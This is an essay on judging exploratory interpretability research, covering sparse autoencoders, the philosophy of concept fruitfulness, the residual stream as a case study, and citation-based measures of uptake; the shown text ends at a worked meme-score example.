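# Judging interpretability research that makes no predictions: fruitfulness and uptake as standards

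## What exploratory interpretability work produces, and why the usual tests fit it badly

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally and try to describe what they find. The billions of numbers in a large language model are set by a training process rather than by hand, and the people who ran the training cannot tell just by looking at those numbers why the model gives one answer rather than another.

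Some interpretability papers test a hypothesis or beat an earlier method on a standard measurement, and scientists have long experience judging such papers. Others only describe, map and name. The usual tests are little help to a reviewer assessing one of these papers or a funder choosing between two. One alternative is to look at what the work leads to. Fruitfulness is the capacity of a concept or finding to make possible further questions, distinctions, results or tools. Uptake is other people's later use of a work, such as citing it, adopting its terms, building on its methods or acting on its findings. Whether either can serve as a standard depends first on what this kind of research is.

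### The basic vocabulary

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Weights, which are numbers learned during training, connect each layer to the next. For each input, every neuron produces a number called its activation, and a layer's activations form a vector in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve or the colour green, and researchers often take it to be a direction in that space. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

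This way of dividing up a network owes much to *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared the first pictures of the insides of networks with Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, the seventeenth-century book that showed cells under a microscope. It proposed treating single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious study, and spending thousands of hours tracing the connections. Most interpretability work at the time looked instead for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour.

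Single neurons proved an awkward unit of analysis because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The best-known explanation, though a disputed one, is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a vector of activations $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the recipe. An encoder maps $x$ to a longer list of numbers $f(x)$, one for each dictionary entry, and sets the negative ones to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Training minimises

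$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The first term is the error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. Researchers then treat each entry as a candidate feature and try to work out what it stands for. Der, Kamath and Thompson, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) in June, still described SAEs as a valuable tool.

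Two other common tools are probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property they have chosen, such as whether a sentence is in French. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs, and observing how its behaviour changes.

### What comes out of exploratory work

Exploratory work describes, classifies and varies phenomena without testing a hypothesis stated beforehand. Its product may be a single description ("this neuron responds to curves") or a catalogue of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-size commercial language model. Sometimes the product is a picture, like the DeepDream images, which researchers made by altering photographs to activate parts of a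 network more strongly. It can also be a name, such as "polysemanticity", or an instrument, such as the SAE.

Such work makes no predictions in the sense that the researchers fixed no hypothesis beforehand whose failure would have counted against the work. Many claims in the resulting paper can still be false. For example, anyone can check whether the neuron really responds to curves. *Zoom In* also made the general claim that features are the fundamental units of networks and correspond to directions, and the newsletter Dynamically Typed, in *Distill*, pointed out that one could hold claims like this to the standard of falsifiability.

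The same procedure can be exploratory in one study and not in another. Beauchemin and Staley argue in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation* that an experiment is exploratory because of its context and aims, and they use this to distinguish two kinds of search for new physics at the same particle collider. By the same reasoning, a researcher who trains an SAE to see what turns up is exploring, but would be testing a prediction if they had first announced what the SAE should contain.

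### Exploration as a kind of experiment

Philosophers of science long treated experiments as tests of theories and said little about other kinds of experiment. In *Entering New Fields*, the historian Friedrich Steinle (1997) called some of these "exploratory experimentation". He described it as work not driven by any specific theory, typical of periods when researchers have no theory of their subject or even no concepts for it.

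Steinle's main example, set out in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), is the discovery of electromagnetism. In July 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current acts on a compass needle. Researchers across Europe easily repeated the experiment but could not say what they had seen. They were used to thinking in terms of attraction and repulsion, which did not seem to fit the needle's behaviour. The apparatus was a battery, a wire and a needle, yet researchers often needed half a page to describe one arrangement of it, using the points of the compass to give the positions of the battery and the experimenter. Each description applied only to that arrangement.

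Steinle argues that researchers need a reliable language before they can state a hypothesis, let alone design an experiment to test it. Where that language is missing, experiments have to help build it. André-Marie Ampère in Paris and Michael Faraday in London each did this within about a year and a half of the discovery, but their concepts were incompatible. Most contemporaries who knew Faraday's concepts could barely understand them until James Clerk Maxwell began to put them into mathematical form in the late 1850s.

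This work was methodical. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, identifies four characteristics in Steinle's account. The experimenter varies the conditions systematically and tries to state regularities, often in if-then form. This frequently requires revising old concepts or forming new ones. The experimenter may also look for the simplest arrangement that still shows the effect. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, argues that "wide" instruments, which measure many things at once, lead scientists away from hypothesis-testing for reasons of efficiency. A DNA microarray, for example, compares thousands of a cell's RNA sequences simultaneously. An SAE looks like a wide instrument in this sense, since one training run yields a large dictionary and nobody could write down a hypothesis for each entry in advance.

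Statisticians and psychologists often use "exploratory" differently. After many findings in psychology failed to replicate, Wagenmakers and colleagues proposed in 2012 that an analysis is confirmatory if the researchers fixed it before seeing the data, and exploratory otherwise. They accept even statistically invalid exploratory analyses, provided researchers label them honestly. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, think this gets exploration badly wrong. They see no reason why misusing statistics should reliably lead to discoveries, and remark that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or equipment. They also object that the label excuses selective reporting.

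Feest and Devezer's own account of exploration rests on systematic variation, of experiments or of models, and on conceptual openness, meaning that it is not yet clear how far existing concepts apply. Theory may guide the search, which usually spans many projects, so a single paper seldom contains all of it. Researchers should be thorough and state their assumptions. A paper that trains one SAE, shows a dozen appealing features and leaves out the rest would count as exploratory under the statistical definition, but barely so under this stricter account.

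### Novelty, benchmark gain and confirmed prediction

*Scaling Monosemanticity* shows the trouble with using novelty as a test. SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, which the paper quoted in the LessWrong summary already called "a standard method". In October 2023 Anthropic's interpretability team had published features from a small one-layer language model on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Seven months later Templeton and colleagues applied the same approach to a production model, which settled the open question of whether it works beyond small models. A reviewer who counts new methods would find little to reward in this. Counting the results as new because nobody had seen those features before would make the test too weak, since a catalogue of any freshly trained network would also pass.

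Benchmarks are also a poor test because they can mislead researchers. People who build SAEs try to improve numbers such as the accuracy of the reconstruction and the count of dictionary entries it takes. A known defect of the L1 penalty is that it grows with the size of each $f_i$, so training shrinks even the activations that ought to be large. Anthropic's team instead tried a penalty based on $\tanh$, which levels off, so that a very active feature is penalised hardly more than a fairly active one. The summary statistics looked very promising at first. Olah and Jermyn (2024) report in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that when the researchers looked at the features themselves, they realised the numbers had misled them.

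In a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a team describes training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with a $\tanh$ penalty. Under one theory of what was going wrong, a strong enough penalty should have eliminated high-density features, those active on a large share of all inputs. It did not, and the team set the approach aside. A leaderboard built on the early statistics might well have put the $\tanh$ version ahead. A later SAE design on the Thread uses a $\tanh$ penalty again, with a different activation function and an extra loss term, so the idea had some merit. Benchmarks are still worth having, and the team uses them all the time, but it warns in another post that an SAE's loss tracks the usefulness of its features only imperfectly, so someone still has to examine them.

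Prediction is the most defensible of the three tests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and elsewhere, treats it as a way to validate an explanation of a network. Yet a prediction can come true while the description behind it is too coarse. Goel, Kauvar and Turner give an example in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both fired on the word "green", had similar top examples and pushed the output towards green-related words. From those descriptions, one would expect both features to affect the answer, but suppressing feature B changed it from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing feature A had no effect.

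If the researchers had happened to test only B, they would have confirmed a prediction using a description that fitted A equally well. Instead they looked at which later features each one connects to. Feature A feeds into features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character strings that web designers use. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

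They then measured how well such descriptions predict a feature's effects. For ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates by how likely each was to change a given answer. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the examples that most activate each feature, the standard way to describe one. It scored 0.355 when also given the output words each feature most promotes and its downstream connections. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these posts like remarks at a lab meeting, but 0.457 is uncomfortably close to chance for a method the field relies on.

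This supports testing predictions, since a test exposed a gap that the descriptions had hidden, but it also counts against using prediction as the only standard. The researchers could make the prediction about hex codes only after somebody had found the features, described them and traced their connections, and a judge who counts only confirmed predictions gives that earlier work no credit. Some researchers still want exploration to end in a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind favoured proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can yet test directly.

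### Rigour without a hypothesis

Olah and Jermyn, who both work on interpretability at Anthropic, argue that exploratory work can be rigorous, even if none of the usual tests is enough by itself. They say young sciences tend to start with qualitative results. For example, biologists discovered cells long before doctors counted white blood cells in cancer research. But most researchers trained in mature fields and bring instincts that suit those fields.

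The main such instinct is to trust summary statistics. Olah and Jermyn recall Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted. They write that some interpretability papers define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it carefully, with many error bars. This care is misplaced if nobody has shown that the metric tracks the property. They call this a kind of cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's term for research that imitates the form of science without the substance.

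A single number can help researchers choose between two known hypotheses, but it is of little use for finding new ones. A physicist choosing between general relativity and one named rival can look for a number on which the two differ. But a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy could not have listed the right hypothesis, because nobody knew about nuclear physics yet. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is closer to the second situation.

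In place of statistical significance, some interpretability researchers offer what they call the signal of structure, a pattern in the observations so complex that it cannot be noise or an artifact of measurement, and so must reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands what. Their model case is the cells Hooke saw through his microscope, which no flaw in a lens could have produced. They put the weights between curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in the same class, since people may argue over what the pattern means but hardly over whether there is one. They add that such evidence survives cherry-picking, because Hooke's cells would be real even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and not reported them.

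That last claim seems right for cells but risky to apply generally. One good sighting shows that a thing exists, but not how common it is, so a dozen clear features from an SAE do not show that the other entries in its dictionary are clear. Showing that requires the thorough search that Feest and Devezer ask for. Olah and Jermyn themselves say that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative work. They give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, and which can look richly structured simply because the image was. Researchers have to consider every other possible source of the structure, and this is harder with an SAE than with a lens because they train the SAE to produce sparse, separate-looking pieces.

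Even if the structure is real, it may be of no use to anyone, and testing it rigorously won't show whether it is useful. Four further standards concern the work's later effects. Exploratory work may supply a fruitful concept, one that lets researchers ask questions and draw distinctions they could not before. Other researchers may adopt its new terms and keep using them in their own work. Its findings may lead somebody to build a new method. And people who audit models or work on their safety may use the findings to decide what to do.

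## What makes a concept fruitful

A reviewer who wants to use fruitfulness as a standard has to know what a concept should make possible, and for whom. Philosophers of science have argued over this since the middle of the twentieth century, though mostly with theories in mind. Fruitfulness matters more in judging a concept such as "temperature" or "polysemanticity", because a concept, unlike a theory, cannot be false, although people can use it to make false claims.

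### Carnap's criteria and the redefinition of "planet"

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a concept too vague or muddled for serious inquiry with a new one. He set four criteria for a good replacement. It should be sufficiently similar to the old concept, and sufficiently exact, fruitful and simple. He defined "fruitful" narrowly, as useful for formulating many universal statements, by which he meant empirical laws or theorems of logic. Temperature is clearly fruitful in this sense because it occurs in many empirical laws, including the ideal gas law.

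By Carnap's measure, interpretability has hardly any fruitful concepts. Polysemanticity, for example, appears in no law. The same is true of many concepts in biology and the earth sciences, which is why the philosopher Philip Kitcher objected to the measure. He proposed that a scientific concept is fruitful if it helps to answer significant questions. For "gene", these include how to find the genes in a fully sequenced genome, and whether one can speak of "a gene for" some trait without implying that genes alone determine it. This standard suits interpretability better, but someone still has to decide which questions are significant.

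One option is to call a new concept fruitful to the extent that adopting it would, in the ordinary course of research, bring the people replacing the old concept closer to their theoretical goals. Achieving these goals would improve a theory in some recognised respect, such as scope, coherence or explanatory power. The phrase "in the ordinary course of research" excludes flukes, such as a bad definition that happens to give somebody a good idea.

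The redefinition of "planet" illustrates this. Before 2006, astronomers agreed on nine planets but had no agreed definition of the term. The discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune that closely resembles Pluto, led the International Astronomical Union to choose between two definitions. The draft definition required a planet to orbit the Sun and be large enough for its own gravity to have made it round, which would have included both Pluto and Eris. The adopted definition also requires a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood of debris, which excludes them both.

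One of the Union's goals was clear nomenclature, which the two definitions served about equally well. Both were vague at the edges, since astronomers could ask how round a body had to be or how clear its neighbourhood. The other goal was a classification that reflects current understanding of the solar system. Let $\mu$ be the mass of a body divided by the total mass of everything else in its neighbourhood. For each of the eight bodies from Mercury to Neptune, $\mu$ is above 5,000. For Pluto it is 0.07, for Eris 0.1, and for the largest asteroid 0.33. This gap arises because, as a solar system ages, one body may come to dominate its region by absorbing or scattering the rest. A low $\mu$ marks a body whose growth stopped before that happened. The extra condition therefore reflects something about how the solar system formed that the draft definition did not.

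Astronomers could make this argument from facts about the solar system, without waiting to see whether textbooks adopted the new definition. Someone proposing a new term in interpretability could sometimes do the same, by showing that things grouped together under the old vocabulary differ in important ways. Goel, Kauvar and Turner's two "green" features, which look alike but feed into different parts of the model, would be a good first case to try.

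The weakness of this approach is that the goals are those of whoever makes the concept. A philosopher trying to reduce all of science to statements about sense-data could have concepts that were fruitful for that project, even if the project was hopeless. An interpretability team might coin a term that sorts its own SAE features perfectly but doesn't help anyone else. A public standard needs goals that people outside the team share.

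### Kuhn's values and McMullin's two kinds of fertility

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn names five things scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought fruitfulness was somewhat less standard than the others but especially important in scientists' actual decisions. For Kuhn, a fruitful theory reveals new phenomena or previously unnoticed relationships among known ones.

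Kuhn regarded all five criteria as values rather than rules, so two scientists can share them and still choose different theories. McMullin (1983), in *Values in Science*, explains that scientists may disagree about how fertile a theory is, or about how much fertility should count against, say, accuracy. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein did not dispute the predictions of quantum theory, but Einstein thought the theory lacked coherence and fitted badly with the rest of physics. Bohr admitted that it fitted badly with classical physics but cared less about this. Kuhn even thought such disagreement useful, because it spreads the risk of backing something new. So when two reviewers disagree about a descriptive interpretability paper, neither has necessarily made a mistake, and a funder who waits for them to agree will fund very little new work.

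McMullin counts novel predictions as part of fertility, but thinks it more important that a theory has imaginative resources. Like a good metaphor, such a theory suggests ways to deal with anomalies and to extend it into new areas. In a 1976 paper, McMullin had distinguished proven fertility, a theory's record of suggesting the right changes when they were needed and extending to areas nobody had foreseen, from untested fertility, its promise of doing so in the future. He cared mainly about proven fertility because he thought it was evidence that the theory described something real. If it didn't, it would be hard to explain why the theory's structure kept pointing scientists to the right corrections.

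A reviewer can judge a paper published last month only by its promise, because it has no record of uptake yet. The reviewer therefore needs to know whether promise has any value, and a historian looking back needs to know what a record of uptake adds to it.

### Nolan's challenge

Nolan (1999), in *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?*, doubts that fertility deserves a separate place on lists like Kuhn's. If a fertile theory is one that raises many new problems, then praising its fertility means counting those problems in its favor. Kuhn had suggested that scientists like a theory that leaves them something to work on. Nolan grants that this may be true as psychology, but he groups it with other practical attractions, such as being good for attracting grants, which are reasons to work on a theory but don't show that it is a good one.

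Nolan counts a theory as fertile to the extent that later versions of it can explain new phenomena, resolve anomalies, unify separate areas or improve in other ways. Revision alone is not a merit, since scientists can constantly revise a theory while it gets more and more wrong. On this account, fertility is valuable because it may lead to other virtues that are worth having anyway, such as accuracy, scope and unification.

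It is harder to explain why proven fertility should count in a theory's favor, because researchers already have the benefits it produced. Nolan imagines a theory V1 that conflicts with new evidence. Researchers alter it to get V2, then drop a simplification to get V3, which makes a correct prediction in a new area. A rival, U1, is new but exactly as good as V3 in every other respect. McMullin would prefer V3. But both theories now fit the same evidence, so it is unclear why their histories should matter.

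Nolan's answer is that a more general claim runs through the whole V series, and that this claim has a record of its own. Gases are a convenient example. For one mole of gas with pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$, where $R$, $a$ and $b$ are constants, physicists went from the first of these equations to the third:

$$PV=RT \qquad P(V-b)=RT \qquad \left(P+\frac{a}{V^2}\right)(V-b)=RT$$

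The constant $b$ accounts for the size of the molecules, and $a$ for the attraction between them. The first equation is false of real gases, and the second is only a little more accurate. Neither revision changed the general claim that gases consist of molecules whose behaviour explains that of the gas.

Many people think evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis came first than when somebody built it to fit the evidence. The general claim behind V3 existed before the new evidence came in, but nobody had yet thought of the one behind U1. So V3 inherits some support that U1 lacks.

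This makes Nolan's conclusion conditional. Proven fertility is a merit only if later evidence counts for more, which some philosophers deny. Even then, it is valuable for that reason and not in its own right.

Schindler (2016), in *Theoretical Fertility McMullin-style*, thinks evidence does not support the general claim just because the claim came first. The claim must also predict the evidence, and "Gases consist of molecules" does not predict the corrections $a$ and $b$. If it had, the failures of the first equation would not have been anomalies. Nolan also sets no limit on how general the claim may be. "Unobservable things exist" is older than all three equations, and it would be absurd to count every success of chemistry in its favour.

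Schindler also complains that Nolan ignores McMullin's reason for valuing the record. McMullin thought that good changes come from removing simplifications that scientists had made knowingly. Treating gas molecules as points was a convenience from the start, so giving them a size was not an ad hoc way to save the equation, and that is a merit even if the change predicted nothing.

This is the best reply to Nolan, because it names something good about a theory's history that does not depend on counting predictions.

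However, McMullin's favourite example, Bohr's model of the atom, does not support it. In this model, which physicists kept modifying between 1913 and 1925, electrons orbit the nucleus like planets. McMullin saw the move from circular to elliptical orbits as the removal of a simplification. But Schindler shows that Arnold Sommerfeld, who worked out the elliptical orbits in 1915 and 1916, kept the circular ones and even thought them the most likely. Sommerfeld added the ellipses to account for fine detail in the spectrum of hydrogen, and Einstein still called the result a revelation.

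Physicists were less willing to accept a change in the theory of heat. That theory gives the ratio of a gas's two specific heats as $(n+2)/n$, where $n$ is the number of ways in which a molecule can move. For common gases with two atoms per molecule, the measured ratio was about 1.4. If molecules travel, rotate and vibrate, then $n=6$ and the ratio is 1.33. In 1876 Ludwig Boltzmann left out the vibration, which gives $n=5$ and a ratio of exactly 1.4. This matched the measurements, but James Clerk Maxwell objected because the light that gases emit seemed to show that their molecules do vibrate. Physicists evidently distinguish changes that develop naturally from a theory from changes made only to save it. Schindler admits that nobody has yet explained the difference.

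Nolan's account of promise is enough for most judgments about interpretability. Calling a concept fruitful is an incomplete claim until someone says what the concept should produce, such as an explanation or a working tool. One warning from the debate about the record is that changes to a concept are no sign of fertility if researchers have to add a new exception after every awkward result. Fertility also doesn't show that a theory is true. Bohr's theory was fertile, but the well-defined orbits it described do not exist, and Nolan lists phlogiston and the ether among ideas that were fertile in their day.

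### Haueis on forming concepts with tools

Concepts raise a difficulty that Nolan did not have to face. Researchers can test the claim that gases consist of molecules, but they cannot test the concept "molecule" by itself. A concept may be valuable only as a means to an accurate theory, but researchers who lack the concept, like those in Steinle's history of electromagnetism, cannot even state that theory.

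*Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience* (Haueis, 2022) gives an account of how researchers develop a concept. They first define it operationally, using the conditions of an experiment, so that its meaning is tied to what they did and observed. They then compare these conditions with the world outside the laboratory to see whether the concept matters there. They also use tools to fix what the concept refers to.

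In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues studied the optic nerve of the frog. Earlier researchers had shone small spots of light on the retina, assuming that visual neurons report brightness point by point. Lettvin's group suspected that such findings might be true but misleading. They showed the frog many different objects, which they moved with a magnet behind an aluminium hemisphere, and varied the size, shape, speed, path and lighting. Size affected how one type of nerve fibre responded in some contexts, but only convex shapes made it respond at all, so the group called these fibres convexity detectors.

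The group then moved a fly-sized object in front of a photograph of the frog's habitat, and the fibres responded strongly. They did not respond when the group moved the photograph itself, which is why the convexity detector became known as the "bug detector". New electrodes and an electron microscope let the group assign the concept to a class of small fibres. With the microscope, they also found that earlier researchers had underestimated the number of fibres in the nerve by a factor of 30.

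Haueis proposes two norms for telling successful concepts from failed ones. A concept should identify an anchoring cause, an activity characteristic of the whole mechanism under study. It should also be open-ended, so that researchers can apply it outside the setting where it arose and adapt it to what they find there. "Bug detector" meets both norms. Detecting convex moving things is characteristic of how frogs catch prey, and the concept became one instance of "feature detector", which physiologists later applied to many other sensory neurons. Horace Barlow had already written of "fly detectors" in 1953, but he had used spots of light on a retina removed from the frog, and so tied a very similar name to the wrong property.

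The other case is the "default mode" of the brain. Marcus Raichle and colleagues needed a baseline to explain why some brain areas become less active during a task. In 2001 they used positron emission tomography (PET), a type of brain scan, to measure what share of the available oxygen each area extracts from the blood. At rest this share was nearly the same everywhere, and they defined the default mode by that balance. The balance breaks down in diseases of the brain's blood vessels, which suggests that it matters beyond brain imaging. PET was too coarse to pick out the cells that maintain it.

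Two years later another group found a set of areas whose activity rises and falls together, and called it the default mode network. The oxygen measure cannot define this network, because it has the same value in the rest of the brain. Haueis's verdicts on the three concepts are very different:

| Concept | Identifies an anchoring cause? | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|
| Bug detector | Yes | Yes |
| Default mode | Partly | Not so far |
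| Default mode network | No | Yes |

The default mode network, in the last row, illustrates a problem with using uptake as a standard. The concept helped to create a new subfield of brain imaging. Researchers have detected the network in studies of mind-wandering, autobiographical memory, Alzheimer's disease, autism and depression, but they have no agreed account of what it does that would explain why it turns up in all of them. A concept can spread because it captures something general or because it is easy to apply, and we can't tell which from a count of papers.

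Haueis derived these norms from concepts that had already succeeded, which limits their use for judging new ones. It took decades of further work to understand how frogs and toads catch prey, so nobody in 1959 could have been sure that the bug detector was an anchoring cause. A reviewer can check the three steps much sooner, by asking how the researchers defined the concept, whether they tried it outside a toy setting, and whether their tools could show what it refers to.

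### The cortical column, a concept in retirement

A concept can also stay in use after losing the role that made it famous. In 1957 Vernon Mountcastle reported that neurons in the same vertical column of the cat's touch cortex tend to respond to the same kind of stimulus. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found similar columns in the visual cortex, and many neuroscientists came to think of the column as the basic building block of the cortex.

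Later evidence did not support this. Horton and Adams pointed out in 2005 that columns of neurons that respond mainly to one eye exist in some species but not others, and vary a great deal within a species. Nobody had found a visual ability that required them, but neuroscientists continued to talk about columns.

Philipp Haueis argues in *The Death of the Cortical Column?* (2021) that as experimental techniques multiplied, the concept of a cortical column broke up into a patchwork of local uses, each referring to a different kind of structure. He recommends retiring the concept rather than abolishing it. In his view, "column" can no longer name a building block of the cortex, but past research on columns is still useful as a guide and a warning while neuroscientists look for better concepts.

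The column was fruitful in Kuhn's sense because it led researchers to phenomena they would otherwise have missed. Its flexibility helped it spread, but also let it come to mean several things at once. Someone who counted only the papers that use the word could easily overlook this change in meaning.

### The residual stream

Interpretability has a concept whose early history is short enough to check against these criteria. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each by a vector. Every layer adds something to that vector. If $x_0$ is the vector at the start and $a_l$ is what layer $l$ adds, then after $L$ layers

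$$x_L=x_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}a_l$$

Since 2015, engineers had built networks in which each layer adds its output to a running total, because this makes deep networks easier to train. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues (2021) treated this total as an object in its own right and called it the residual stream. They described it as a communication channel that layers read from and write to. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

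The concept of the residual stream let researchers describe how distant layers interact. If an early layer writes to the stream with a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and a much later one reads from it with $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ describes a direct connection between them, whatever lies in between. Elhage and colleagues called such products virtual weights.

They also studied very small transformers that contain only attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They could write the output of such a model as a sum of separate paths through it. With no layers, the only path is $W_UW_E$, where $W_E$ turns the current token into a vector and $W_U$ turns that vector into scores for the next token. This model can learn only which token tends to follow which. Each head in a one-layer model adds another path. They found induction heads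 in two-layer models, where some paths run through two heads. An induction head uses the output of an earlier head to find a previous occurrence of the current token, and predicts that the same token will follow it as last time.

The concept also raised new questions. One was how the layers share the stream, since large models have far more neurons writing to it than it has dimensions. Another was whether single coordinates of the stream mean anything. The algebra suggests they don't, since one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the output. But in trained models some coordinates turned out to be special. In 2023 Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that treats each coordinate separately. Researchers had drawn from the residual stream an expectation definite enough to be wrong, which many descriptive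 concepts don't provide.

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, and many steering methods add their vector to it. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The blogger nostalgebraist had already read predictions from the residual stream partway through a model in 2020. Geva and colleagues, who described feed-forward layers as key-value memories, also noted that later layers refine the result by adding to it. It is safer to credit Elhage and colleagues with the name "residual stream" and the analysis of paths than with the general idea of looking at the sum.

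The residual stream does well on exactness and simplicity, and it stays close to the older notion of a "hidden state". It meets Carnap's demand for universal statements too easily, because engineers built the equation above into every transformer of this design, so it holds even for an untrained one with random weights. On Haueis's criteria the concept is clearly open-ended, and steering shows that changing the stream affects what a model does. The comparison with real conditions was weaker at first, because the analysis of paths came from toy models with at most two layers, and Elhage and colleagues admitted that they had made much less progress with the feed-forward layers that real models also contain.

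Since the equation cannot fail, no experiment could have refuted the residual stream, but the concept could still have been unfruitful. If "hidden state" could replace it in every sentence without loss, the new term would have added nothing. The virtual weights might have looked just like products of random matrices. The paths might also have been useless in practice. In a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, a path can go through any one head in each layer or bypass that layer's heads, which makes $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion. If every behaviour depended roughly equally on billions of these, the sum would be correct but nobody could learn anything from it. Induction heads showed that, at least in small models, a few paths can account for a recognisable behaviour.

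A careful reviewer could have checked all of this in 2021. The only other way the term could fail was if nobody outside the original team found a use for it, and establishing that requires counting how often others used it.

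## Counting the adoption of coined concepts

The easiest way to find out whether anyone outside the original team found a use for "residual stream" is to count the papers that cite Elhage and colleagues. The count takes minutes, and anyone can repeat it. But a citation shows only that another author mentioned the paper. Learning more requires looking at why authors cite it, whether they use its terms, and what they say when asked.

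### What a citation is worth

*Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey in which 9,380 researchers rated 17,154 references from their own papers by how much each had influenced their research choices. A score of 1 meant that the paper would have been very similar without the reference, and 5 meant that the reference had motivated the whole project. The researchers gave 54% of the references a 1 or 2.

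Highly cited papers are more likely to have influenced the authors who cite them. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate a 6.2% chance that a reference with a single citation had a major influence (a score of 4 or 5), against 15.6% for one with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Even the most cited papers therefore get most of their citations from authors who don't regard them as a major influence. Popularity may also reinforce itself and explain part of the difference, since respondents who saw that a paper had few citations rated its quality lower than respondents who did not see the count.

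Citation counts are more useful when the citations are sorted by purpose. Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, automatically labels citations as background, use of a method or comparison of results, and marks some as "highly influential". *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists use large general-purpose AI models, relies on the text around each citation to separate papers that merely mention a model from papers that run or customise it. This method misses papers that cite a model once in the introduction and use it later without repeating the citation. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), which used a language model to do the sorting, describes a further problem called "ambient" adoption, in which people may stop citing a tool once it is part of everybody's standard equipment.

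Papers that introduce concepts disappear from reference lists in the same way. Few physicists who mention general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 paper. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", and Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) measured it in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*. They used machine learning to find the catchphrases physicists use for a discovery, matched each to its founding paper, and counted the papers that use the phrase without citing the source. Across 343 topics in physics, founding papers had on average about one such hidden citation for every ordinary one. The paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for every ordinary one. Meng and colleagues call the figures for individual papers provisional, because their method works on whole topics.

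Topics with more citations also have more hidden ones. But the chance that an author who mentions a topic also cites its founding paper is almost unrelated to how many citations the topic has (a correlation of 0.016), and it tends to fall as researchers mention the topic more often (−0.611). A widely absorbed coined concept can therefore look, in the citation record, like one that people are beginning to forget.

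### The meme score

Counting the words themselves avoids this problem, but common words like "method" appear everywhere. *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes* (Tobias Kuhn, Perc and Helbing, 2014) deals with this by combining words with citations. They borrowed "meme" from Richard Dawkins, who coined it for a piece of culture that people copy from one another. They define a scientific meme as a short stretch of text that citing papers repeat.

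For a term $m$, the propagation score $P_m$ and the meme score $M_m$ are

$$P_m=\frac{d_{m\to m}}{d_{\to m}}\Big/\frac{d_{m\to \overline{m}}}{d_{\to \overline{m}}}\qquad\qquad M_m=f_m P_m$$

Here $d_{\to m}$ is the number of papers that cite at least one paper containing the term, and $d_{m\to m}$ is how many of those citing papers also contain it. The "sticking factor" is the ratio $d_{m\to m}/d_{\to m}$. The number of papers that cite no paper containing the term is $d_{\to\overline{m}}$, and $d_{m\to\overline{m}}$ is how many of those contain it. The "sparking factor" is the ratio $d_{m\to\overline{m}}/d_{\to\overline{m}}$. The share of all papers that contain the term is $f_m$.

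Here is an invented example. A field has published 1,000 papers. Of these, 200 cite a paper that uses a certain term, and 80 of the 200 use it too. The other 800 cite no such paper, and 20 of them use the term. Then

$$P_m=\frac{80}{200}\Big/\frac{20}{800}=\frac{0.4}{0.025}=16\qquad\qquad M_m=\frac{100}{1000}\times 16=1.6$$

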